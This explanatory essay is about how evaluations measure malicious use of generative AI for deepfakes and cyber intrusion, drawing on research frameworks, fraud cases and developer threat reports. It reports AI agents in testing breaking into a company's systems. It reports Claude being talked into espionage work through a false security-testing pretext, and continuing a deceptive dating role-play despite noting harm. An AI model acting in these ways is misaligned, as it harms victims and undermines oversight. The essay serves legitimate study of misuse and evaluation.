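# How evaluations probe deepfakes and cyber attacks made with generative AI

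## What malicious use means and what a test can measure

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images, sound or computer code and produces new material of the same kind. Examples include chatbots, image generators and voice-cloning programs. Malicious use means deliberately using such a system to harm other people. It does not include harm caused by a system's own failure, as when a chatbot makes up a drug dose and a patient believes it.

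Deepfakes and computer intrusion are two of the main forms of malicious use. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that depicts a real person saying or doing something they never did. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which also includes invented faces and film effects. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or network. Generative AI can help an intruder by finding flaws in software or writing code that exploits them.

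*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, sorts the risks of AI by how the harm comes about. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from mass adoption. Malicious use covers cases where somebody intends the harm and uses an AI system to cause it. This category is based on intent, with little regard to the technology, so it includes faked pornography and network break-ins as well as mass manipulation and biological weapons.

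Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories overlap, and a case from the summer of 2026 falls near the boundary of malicious use. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats the breach as a case of misaligned goals and loss of control, though technically it was an intrusion like any other. An intrusion is malicious use only if a person is using the model for a harmful purpose, and a test of the model alone does not include that person.

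### How a fake harms and how an intrusion harms

A deepfake can cause harm as soon as someone shares it. A pornographic fake injures the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, which is why Bengio and colleagues say that detection alone cannot deal with all such harm. Fraud is a partial exception, because a criminal cannot profit from a cloned voice without a phone call, a believable story and a victim who can move money.

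Intrusions depend much more than deepfakes on steps that come after the model generates its output. Attackers look for a target, find a weakness, build an exploit for it, get in, keep their access, and then steal or destroy what they came for, a sequence security specialists call the attack chain. Even perfect exploit code is harmless if nobody can deliver it or if defenders notice the entry within the hour. Evaluators can therefore learn rather little about break-ins from a batch of generated code, though they can learn quite a lot about the harm from deepfakes by examining generated pictures.

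Deepfakes and intrusions also differ in what makes them wrong. For many deepfakes, it is the lack of consent. An actor may license a studio to put their face on a stunt double, but applying the same technique to a classmate's photograph without their consent is abuse. Consent is not always the deciding factor, because sexual images of children are abuse whatever anyone agreed to, and in a fraud the person deceived is usually not the person depicted. For intrusions, it is the lack of authorisation. Penetration testers attack a network at its owner's request, following much the same steps as a criminal would. Security professionals call such skills dual use because both attackers and defenders can use them.

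A model's output doesn't show whether there was consent or authorisation. Two people can type the same request and receive the same code, even if only one of them has the system owner's permission to run it. This complicates the design of both tests and safeguards (measures that stop or limit misuse, such as filters or checks on who the user is). Bengio and colleagues point out that blocking all security questions would hamper the defenders who ask them.

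### Four things an evaluation may measure

Published evaluations of malicious use tend to report a percentage. These percentages measure at least four different things, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

A capability test measures **what the model can do**, usually with the safeguards switched off. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, plus some that nobody had planted. For synthetic media, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners took AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. The listeners' role was only to measure how good the clones were. The result doesn't show whether an ordinary person could have made the clones, or whether a bank clerk would have acted on one.

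Some tests measure what a model will do when asked, leaving its safeguards on and counting refusals. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 prompts imitating someone who uses a chat assistant to help with an attack. They checked separately whether leading models answered and whether the answers were correct. The models mostly complied, but their accuracy was moderate, so the compliance rate alone would have overstated how much help they gave. Refusals can also hide a model's ability, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. A comparable test of an image generator would submit photographs of consenting adults and count how often the system declines to make a sexual picture. The result would apply only to that product, and users it turns away can look for a tool with no safeguards.

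Some tests measure uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with the AI system than with the tools they already had. What they could do without the system is the baseline. In security, researchers have run uplift trials with capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the player exploits a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string. An equivalent for deepfakes would ask volunteers to imitate a consenting speaker, some with a cloning tool and some with ordinary audio software, and compare the recordings. The result depends on who takes part, so a gain measured among students may not hold for a professional gang. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes adversaries by six attributes, one of which, prior knowledge, has five levels from uninformed to authoritative.

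Finding out **what harm follows** takes evidence from outside the laboratory. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true share may be higher, because victims who never learned of the images could not report them. Bengio and colleagues collect industry figures on cyber attacks, including an 87% rise in one year in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Attack counts alone cannot establish what caused the attacks, and Bengio and colleagues judge AI's part in the broader trend to be limited and probably secondary.

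### Plausibility, performance, observed use

These measurements take very different amounts of time and money, so it helps to do them in some order. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) offer one in *The PPOu Framework*, which is named for plausibility, performance and observed use. The aim is to estimate how likely anyone is to use a system X for a misuse Y. Someone has to choose Y beforehand, for example from past incidents or by asking experts, so a misuse that nobody thinks of goes untested.

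A plausibility test checks whether model X can do Y even once. The testers work out what skills Y requires, decide what would count as success and then try it, usually by red-teaming, which means acting as an adversary. Developers and users can improve a model considerably after its main training, by training it further or giving it better tools. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, which means treating X as able to do Y if such improvements could plausibly make it so. One success shows that X can do Y, but repeated failures can't fully rule it out, because they may reflect poor prompts rather than a limit of the model. Goldstein and Sastry call this difficulty the capability elicitation problem.

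Performance means how well X does Y, including how reliably, at what cost, with how much effort, and compared with what. The comparison is easy to forget. Goldstein and Sastry recall an exercise from a neighbouring field, in which students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the study had not compared the chatbot with a search engine. In computer security, the right baseline depends on the worry. An AI system that looks for bugs by feeding programs malformed input should be compared with existing software for that job, while one that might run attacks by itself should be compared with human experts.

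Field experiments can test performance under close to real conditions. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which the researchers Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written ones only a few percent less often, so a campaign of fake constituents could work. The experiment could not show whether anyone would choose to run such a campaign, because political scientists sent the letters.

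At the observed-use stage, investigators want to know exactly what people do with X, who they are and how often they do it. The answers can be surprising. In the 1980s, American government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. People who misuse a system try not to be seen, however, so the cases that come to light may differ systematically from those that do not. Collecting more of the visible cases can even make the bias worse. Today's pattern also may not hold for the next model.

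In practice the stages run in parallel, and testers return to the first stage when someone discovers a misuse in the real world. The framework has no separate stage for refusals. Red-teamers may try to get around them while testing plausibility, and Goldstein and Sastry say performance tests should include versions without guardrails, since criminals may have those. They focus mainly on humans using AI systems and say less about agents that act on their own, which looks like a bigger omission now than in 2024.

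### The model, its users and society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) classifies evaluations differently, by how much of the world around the model they include. The capability layer covers the model and its parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer adds the people who use the system or encounter its output. The systemic impact layer adds institutions, the economy and society at large. For a cloned voice, an evaluator at the capability layer scores how closely it matches the original. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator watches people try to make a clone or tests whether they are fooled by one. At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator might study whether courts can still rely on recordings as evidence.

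The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Inspecting each component separately works tolerably well for a constrained industrial process but fails where people and software can combine in unplanned ways. Whether a capability does harm depends on context, which Weidinger and colleagues describe as "who uses the AI system, to what end, and under which circumstances". They regard capability tests as a critical but insufficient early indicator of downstream harm. The layers have no fixed order, and one exercise can belong to two of them. For example, red-teaming provides evidence about the model through the attacks that succeed, and also about what a malicious user would face if it records how much trouble the red-teamer had.

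The layers only partly overlap with Goldstein and Sastry's stages. A single criminal caught using a chatbot counts as observed use but is hardly a systemic impact, and a systemic impact can arise without any malicious user. The layers are also broader than the stages, since they apply to any harm from generative AI. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which is about disagreement among the people who label training data, also uses them.

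Weidinger and colleagues surveyed evaluations up to October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer and three quarters dealt with text. They found four for audio and none for video, which left deepfakes badly covered. Few tests had human participants. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found the same scarcity, and noted that the tests that did involve people or longer conversations were mostly red-teaming and assumed a malicious user. Such tests are only partly helpful for studying malicious use, because a red-teamer is a specialist acting a role, and real attackers may have less skill, more patience, or a different aim.

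### The parts of a risk

Engineers usually break a risk assessment into three tasks. They identify a hazard, meaning something that could do harm, then estimate its frequency, or how often it will happen, and its consequence when it does. Lukošiūtė and Swanda apply this to AI and intrusion, where the hazard is a concrete way of misusing a model, such as having it search code for weaknesses. An evaluator identifies a hazard by choosing what to test. The model's score then helps estimate part of the frequency, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works. The score does not measure the other influences on frequency, which are whether the tool saves attackers money, lets them reach more victims, demands little skill or slips past existing defences. Nor does it measure the consequence, which depends on who adopts the tool and what they are after.

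An AI system can score higher than another on a capability benchmark and still add less risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack has four steps that succeed independently, three of them 90% of the time and the last 10% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 7% of the time. A system that performs one of the easy steps perfectly would score 100% on a benchmark for that step, but it raises the attack's success rate only to about 8%. If a system instead performs the hard step half the time, the attack succeeds about 36% of the time, even though the system's benchmark score for that step is 50%.

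Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money, as their real example. Language models write such messages cheaply and well. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, and another count of phishing fell sharply once a provider of free web domains shut down. Perhaps the difficulty of writing messages was never what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails clumsy on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. If so, a test of fluent writing measures the wrong skill. These figures are now old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged that criminals might just be slow to adopt the tools. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it very likely that AI had contributed to a more recent rise in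 phishing and deepfakes. That weakens Lukošiūtė and Swanda's example more than their argument, which was that nobody could have predicted from the capability score whether phishing would rise or fall.

### Who runs the evaluations

Evaluators differ in what they can observe about malicious use. Developers can test a model before release, switch off its safeguards and, if they host it themselves, review records of what users ask. But they may lack expertise in a particular crime, and Goldstein and Sastry observe that staff who believe their company wants to ship a product have a reason to underplay risks. Outside contractors bring other expertise but often sign nondisclosure agreements. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can oversee testing more independently if they get access. None of these groups can monitor how people use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone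 can download and run on their own machine.

Academics run many of the experiments with human participants, within limits set by ethics boards. Weidinger and colleagues think governments and civic groups are often best placed to study effects on society, and a campaign group that works with victims of image abuse may hear of cases that don't appear in any developer's logs. Journalists can get closest to the malicious users. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of a CNN investigation into workers in Ghana hired to spread disinformation. It found that they worked from phones and shared a rent-free apartment, details that no test of a model would have revealed.

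## Choosing what to test for from the record of real misuse

Past incidents are the natural place to start when choosing which misuse to test for. They give evaluators some idea of which kinds of misuse are common and which do the most damage, and these are not the same. They are less helpful for judging what AI contributed, because a case report normally describes what criminals did with a tool but not how they would have managed without it.

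### Press reports up to early 2024

Google researchers Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) made an early count of real misuse in *Generative AI Misuse*. They collected about 200 media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using keyword searches and software that monitors social media, blogs and news sites. After removing duplicates and irrelevant stories, they had 191 cases. Two of the researchers read each report and recorded the tactics involved and, where the reporting allowed an educated guess, the goal.

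Most of the misuse was technically simple. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited ordinary abilities of AI systems, such as copying a voice, and few cases were attacks on the systems themselves. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, usually with cloned audio or video. The most common goals were swaying public opinion (27%), making money from a product or service (21%) and fraud (18%), while harassment accounted for about 6%. Simple misuse could still be very costly. In one case, a finance worker sent $25 million to scammers who had impersonated several colleagues on a video call.

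Marchal and colleagues linked sexual deepfakes of adults to a goal 22 times, 11 times to profit and 8 times to harassment. An evaluator who tests only for harassment, such as by a spiteful classmate, would miss the people who sell fake videos of celebrities or charge to digitally undress people in photographs.

Marchal and colleagues recorded 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal, and the goal was a cyber attack in just three. This is poor evidence that such attacks were rare. Most deepfakes have to reach an audience to work, whereas malicious code works best if nobody notices it, and companies that do notice may keep quiet. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that news outlets prefer sensational stories. Their count also includes research demonstrations, which were not crimes but account for 37 of the 249 pairings. One of the examples is evidently Kreps and Kriner's experiment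 with state legislators. The study is best read as a history of what journalists noticed in 2023 and early 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks.

### Fraud with a borrowed voice or face

In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men accused of taking about $129 million from companies around the world. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the men often started by emailing a company's accounts department, posing as its chief executive and asking for help with a confidential deal. On a phone or video call they then used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. They told the employee to contact a supposed lawyer at a major firm, also an impostor, who explained where to wire the money. The men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The charges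 are unproven, and the men were awaiting extradition from Europe when ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) appeared.

AI supplied the executive's voice and face, but prosecutors say one defendant, Jacob Soall, played British lawyers himself, using a handwritten script. Markovic (2026), in *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*, adds that the script included lines to keep victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. People also moved the proceeds through bank accounts in nine countries and converted them into cryptocurrency. The largest loss Markovic lists is $11.6 million, by a British financial technology company. Two American hospital systems together lost nearly $7.8 million.

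The cloned voice was the only part of the con that needed AI. Criminals posed as executives by email long before they could clone a voice, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, the category that covers such fraud, at $3 billion. Nobody can tell how many of the employees would have paid after only an email and a call from a fake lawyer. A test that resembles this case would have to include the pretext and the demand for secrecy, because they create pressure that someone comparing two recordings in a quiet room doesn't face.

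Calls of this kind seem to be common. Markovic cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of corporate security chiefs reported at least one incident in the past year involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% reported one on a video call. These incidents may have cost the companies nothing, and the survey includes only deepfakes that somebody recognised.

Criminals can also defraud people with generated pictures of people who don't exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a network of fake dating apps that targeted Americans and charged users to keep chatting. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks while posing as invented people, and another company's model generated their pictures. About a quarter of the profiles belonged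 to real people, hired as gig workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the app was genuine.

The dating case is hard to catch by testing a model one request at a time, because each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the charges. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. In some of these, a user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

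### What the crime figures count

The FBI published a separate total for AI-related crime for the first time in its 2025 figures. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints mentioned AI, and that these accounted for more than $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses. That is about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average.

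Most of the reported AI-related losses came from investment scams, which are expensive for their victims with or without AI, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI doubles a fraudster's takings. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses to these scams, out of $8.6 billion lost to investment scams in total. Everything else that people reported as involving AI, from fake romances to fake bosses, comes to only about $261 million.

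According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI lists voice clones among the scammers' methods, along with fake social media profiles, forged identity documents, and videos of public figures or loved ones. The headline total combines all of these, so an evaluator cannot tell from it how much cloned voices alone cost.

The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, iTnews notes, and SecureWorld, in *FBI* (2026), calls the $893 million a floor. This is reasonable, because victims who never suspected a cloned voice will not report one. But some victims may blame AI for a good human mimic, and even when AI was certainly involved, the victim might have lost the same money to a scammer who did not use it. The figure is therefore not a floor for losses that AI caused, though it may be one for losses in which AI played some part.

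One year of data cannot show a trend. The FBI published the 2025 figures in April 2026, so the 2026 figures will appear in spring 2027 if it keeps to that schedule. Until then, court cases are the better guide to 2026, and they suggest that a few groups may do much of the damage. The three men charged in November allegedly took an amount equal to about a seventh of the losses reported in all AI-related complaints in 2025, though over a longer period and partly from companies outside the United States. Complaint counts would give little weight to a group like that. Dollar totals also leave out victims who lose no money, including most people whose faces are used in pornography.

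### Sexual images made without consent

The survey figure of 2.2% in the previous section suggests that this is among the more common forms of malicious use. Criminal cases add some detail about how people do it. In May 2026 American authorities arrested two men under a new law against deepfake pornography. *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (Offenhartz, 2026) describes the material as nude videos and photos of female celebrities. The Justice Department says that one of the men, Arturo Hernandez, published about 113 albums showing around 50 identifiable women, some of whom are not public figures. The albums, in which an ordinary picture of a woman changes into a sexual one, drew nearly a million views. Both men are presumed innocent.

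The division of labour is much simpler here than in the $129 million fraud, because nobody had to keep up a conversation or launder money. According to the prosecutors, the men chose the women, used AI to make the images, and published them. Testing whether an image model will turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one therefore covers most of what the malicious user needs.

In January 2026, users of Grok, the mass-market chatbot built into the social network X, had it alter photographs of real women, and in some cases of children, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Users supplied a photograph and a short request. Earlier cases had often involved specialised undressing apps, whose makers have no interest in an evaluator's findings. It now makes sense to test general-purpose image editors too, using the same safeguard settings the public will encounter.

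### What developers have disclosed about intrusions

The victim of a break-in can often work out what the intruder did, but rarely what software the intruder used. An AI developer can read the intruder's requests if they were made through its service, so much of the public evidence on AI in intrusions comes from developers' threat reports. Break-ins by AI agents during safety tests, like the one at Hugging Face, should be listed separately from real misuse.

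In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) classifies such extortion as "vibe hacking", its term for attacks in which a person gives the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen login. The AI then examines the network and writes and runs scripts until it has finished. The person may not understand the victim's systems at all.

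Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The group had convinced Claude that they were a security firm doing defensive testing, an example of the dual-use problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group connected Claude Code to open-source security tools, and that it then broke in, moved through networks and decided what data to collect. The operation breached some of the government and infrastructure targets.

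The 80 to 90% figure is the model's share of the work, which does not show how much the attack's success depended on the model. If people handled the one step that the model could not, their 10 or 20% may have decided whether the attack succeeded, as with the hard step in the earlier four-step example. Outsiders cannot check the figure without Anthropic's logs, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security critics were sceptical.

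Guru and colleagues, who investigate misuse at Anthropic, got a better idea of what is typical than single cases like these can give. They analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They found that 560 accounts (67%) used AI to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

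An evaluator who tests for the most frequent misuse would therefore concentrate on malware writing, but severity points to lateral movement. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set, and no other technique identified risky users as well. The user's technical skill was a weak guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score.

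The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also devised the score themselves, and they say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 goes back to individual cases, which it calls notable and novel rather than typical. Five of them involve intrusion.

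| Who | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian | Set up phishing sites, ran parts of the break-ins, sorted stolen data, and rebuilt malware that security products had caught | Directed the break-ins and adjusted the AI's working instructions |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion | Explored victims' systems and extracted data, in one theft doing nearly all the work | Set the goals and demanded payment |
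| Chinese-speaking group with about 50 targets, including two computing undergraduates among its members | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock and scouted foreign government networks | Built the system, read its output and took part in the actual break-ins |
| French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe | Helped to develop an exploit and managed other AI agents that did the scouting | Chose the targets and ran the campaign on stolen AI access keys |
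| Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Scouted and tested many weak points in parallel | Set the scope for each target and pursued access to an unreleased Claude model, without success |

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The French activist's case is decent evidence for this, because one person took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. The other cases are less convincing. Anthropic's evidence about the Russian spies is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group. One of the Chinese students had already worked as an intern at a security company, and ShinyHunters already had a record of large thefts. These cases do support a gain in speed. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, collected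 login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours. Anthropic tries to judge uplift in each case by speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI.

### When a fake is the way in

Criminals can use a cloned voice to get passwords as well as payments. Anthropic lists phone calls among the ways the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates tricked employees into giving them access. A caller can do this in their own voice, so the case doesn't prove that voice cloning leads to intrusion. Cloning would help most when the employee knows the person being imitated. That familiarity also made cloning useful in the $129 million fraud.

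The August 2025 report has a chapter on North Koreans who used AI to obtain remote work under false pretences at a larger scale. Employers usually give the people they hire a login, so these workers need no technical break-in. Attackers sometimes have easier options than fakes. The extortionist who went after AI companies also had a way to pass identity checks without a synthetic face. Victims completed a genuine check on a lookalike site, and the attacker took over the verified session.

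Separate tests of hacking and voice cloning can easily miss attacks that combine the two. A test of hacking ability may begin with the model already inside a network, which leaves out the phone call used to get in. A test of a voice clone usually ends once the listener has judged whether the voice is real, before anyone asks for access. To cover the combined attack, an evaluator would need to test whether a help-desk worker who hears the clone resets a password, and then what a model can do with the account.

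### What developers cannot see

Developers' reports are less complete than their detail suggests, because each company mainly sees misuse of its own service. OpenAI and Google publish threat reports, as Anthropic does, but adding up the three companies' cases would not give a total, since one operation can appear in several companies' logs and be only partly visible in each. One dating fraud, for example, used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Misuse of open-weight models is missing from all these logs.

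One attacker may use several accounts or someone else's. The dating operation used a fleet of throwaway accounts. Other attackers use stolen access keys, so their requests appear to come from the legitimate customer. The French activist ran a month-long campaign this way. Guru and colleagues treat each of their 832 accounts as one actor, and they chose accounts with records detailed enough to classify. Careful users who split their work among several accounts or companies would be less likely to be included. The finding that 6.5% of actors used AI for lateral movement therefore describes this sample and is only a rough guess for attackers in general.

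Developers also benefit from publishing these reports, because describing a dangerous operation and its disruption makes their model look capable and their company look vigilant. This incentive doesn't discredit the cases, several of which have outside support. Microsoft, for instance, separately described the hotel wifi attacks that Anthropic attributes to the Russian group. But because of the incentive, a report's general conclusions about how AI has changed crime deserve less weight than what it documents, such as the number of records stolen.

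### From cases to a list of tests

A misuse that appears in several records with different weaknesses is a fairly safe choice for testing. Impersonating executives to get payments appears in the press sample, the New York indictment, the FBI's material and the Gartner survey. Sexual deepfakes appear in victim surveys, press reports and criminal charges. Almost all the evidence of AI working inside a victim's network comes from developers, whose records show it much less often than malware writing. It is still worth testing for, because a single case can expose the data of hundreds of organisations.

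However, evaluators of the newest models cannot learn from past cases what people would do with them. In the cyber cases of September 2026, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity of this kind on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic says these models have stronger safeguards, which may be the reason, but attackers may also not have needed them or may have escaped notice.

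Expert opinion can fill part of the gap. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in trust and safety, the field that deals with harmful content and conduct online. The participants came from companies, universities and civil society in Asia, Europe and North America. Their fields were child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism, and did not include computer intrusion. They thought generative AI was making attacks faster and larger and letting less skilled people take part. They expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first and defenders to catch up later with AI of their own. These are the informed opinions of invited participants and do not measure how often misuse happens.

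Such experts know where a defence is likely to fail, which may not be clear from a list of incidents. Kelley and colleagues give an example from child protection. Platforms find known abuse images by matching their digital fingerprints, which works because a limited number of images has circulated repeatedly. In 2023 the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images received a million reports in one day. It coped because a single viral meme was responsible and software could group the copies. A million different generated images would have no fingerprints on file and could not be grouped. For this misuse, an evaluator should measure how many distinct images a system will produce before its safeguards take effect, as well as how realistic they look.

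## Describing the malicious user before testing

After choosing a misuse to test, an evaluator has to decide what kind of attacker the test will imitate. They set the attacker's skill, tools, time, computing budget and number of attempts. These settings describe an attacker even if the evaluator didn't choose them with one in mind. A test that gives a model one attempt at a puzzle and stops it after an hour imitates an impatient attacker with little money. If a security expert steers the model, the test imitates an attacker with that expertise. A score applies to the attacker the test imitates and may be far too low or too high for another.

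### How the number of attempts changes a score

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 10% of its attempts. If an attacker tries ten times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. With a hundred attempts, success is nearly certain. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

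*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists several published tests of hacking ability that allowed between 3 and 30 attempts. The invented model would score about 27% with 3 attempts and 96% with 30.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. But a model can also average 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. A hundred attempts at each task would then leave its score at 10%. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

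It also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. This is realistic if the attacker has a private copy of the target, such as a program they can take apart at home. A live network, however, can respond to failures. Wei and colleagues give the examples of a login page that locks an account after several wrong guesses and a site that blocks the attacker's address. If each failed attempt carries a one in five chance that defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, even an attacker with unlimited patience would get in only about 36% of the time.

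Attackers who don't care which victim they hit can partly avoid this drawback. If they try ten companies once each, with a 10% chance at each, they again have about a 65% chance of getting into at least one, and each company sees only one attempt. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the attacker wants a particular victim, as a spy usually does, or will take any that pays.

Extra attempts can be inexpensive. Wei and colleagues measured how far a small budget could improve an open-weight coding model's results on puzzles from a competition for high school students. The model solved 58% of them on a single attempt. With eight hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36, they raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms. The gains were largest where failed attempts had no consequences. Having the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked better than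 repeating the attempt unchanged.

That model is far behind those of late 2026, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest, but Wei and colleagues' advice is still useful. They want evaluators to keep raising the number of attempts until the score levels off, and to show that it has. This gives a fair idea of what a determined attacker could do if failed attempts had no consequences, though someone still has to judge how many attempts a defended network would allow. Repeated attempts also take less human effort now. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned that models able to work unaided for longer were making it more feasible to carry out brute-force attacks, which try many possibilities until one works.

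### Six attributes of an attacker

James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, provides a vocabulary for stating assumptions about an attacker, using six attributes with four or five tiers each. Zhang wants evaluators to fill in all six before they design a test, so that anything they leave out is at least visible.

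| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing AI product | Makes AI do things experts thought impossible | How hard to work at bringing out the model's abilities, from better prompts to retraining |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant to the harm | Has intuitive mastery and can innovate | Which parts of the task to supply as hints |
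| Organisational capacity | One to four people who share all the work | A hundred or more, with knowledge that outlasts any member | Whether to use one participant in one session or a team with separate roles over many |
| Operational infrastructure | Has only what the public can get | Runs large permanent facilities | Which software, equipment and access to provide |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | How much to spend on the test |
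| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | How long the test lasts, including time for participants to get used to it |

Prior knowledge has the least obvious effect. An attacker may already be able to map a victim's network and need help only with the next step. A model that is bad at mapping networks will never reach that step in the test, so the tester will record a failure that this attacker would not have suffered. Zhang suggests giving the model the part the attacker could do alone. For a novice, the tester would leave that part out.

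Money matters because models tend to do better if they can run for longer. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which success at cyber tasks rose with the amount of text the model could process, which is also what users pay for. A low-budget test will therefore understate what a rich attacker can do, and it may understate what a poor one can do too. The French activist described in the previous section ran a campaign on stolen AI access keys, so somebody else paid for the computing. An evaluator could record the keys under infrastructure, but a figure for the activist's own money would be misleading.

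Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers had spent, drawing mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. One source for the time tiers is the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. That figure leaves out preparation before the break-in, which Zhang's definition of time horizon includes. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats the data as a rough guide.

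In one sample profile, five criminals want money quickly. They have between $50,000 and $1 million and less than a week, and they know the basics of hacking but little about the victim. Zhang concludes that a test for this group should check whether the model helps them research a victim faster and use specific attack methods with less expertise. The test should also run over several connected sessions, because the group can coordinate its work.

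The tiers are hard to assign consistently. Zhang describes this group's infrastructure as rented but gives it the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. The group's fluency with AI is "intermediate" in the description but "advanced" in the tier. If the scheme's designer can be inconsistent between neighbouring tiers, two companies probably will be too. Zhang did not test how often evaluators would agree.

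### What developers disclose about the attackers they have in mind

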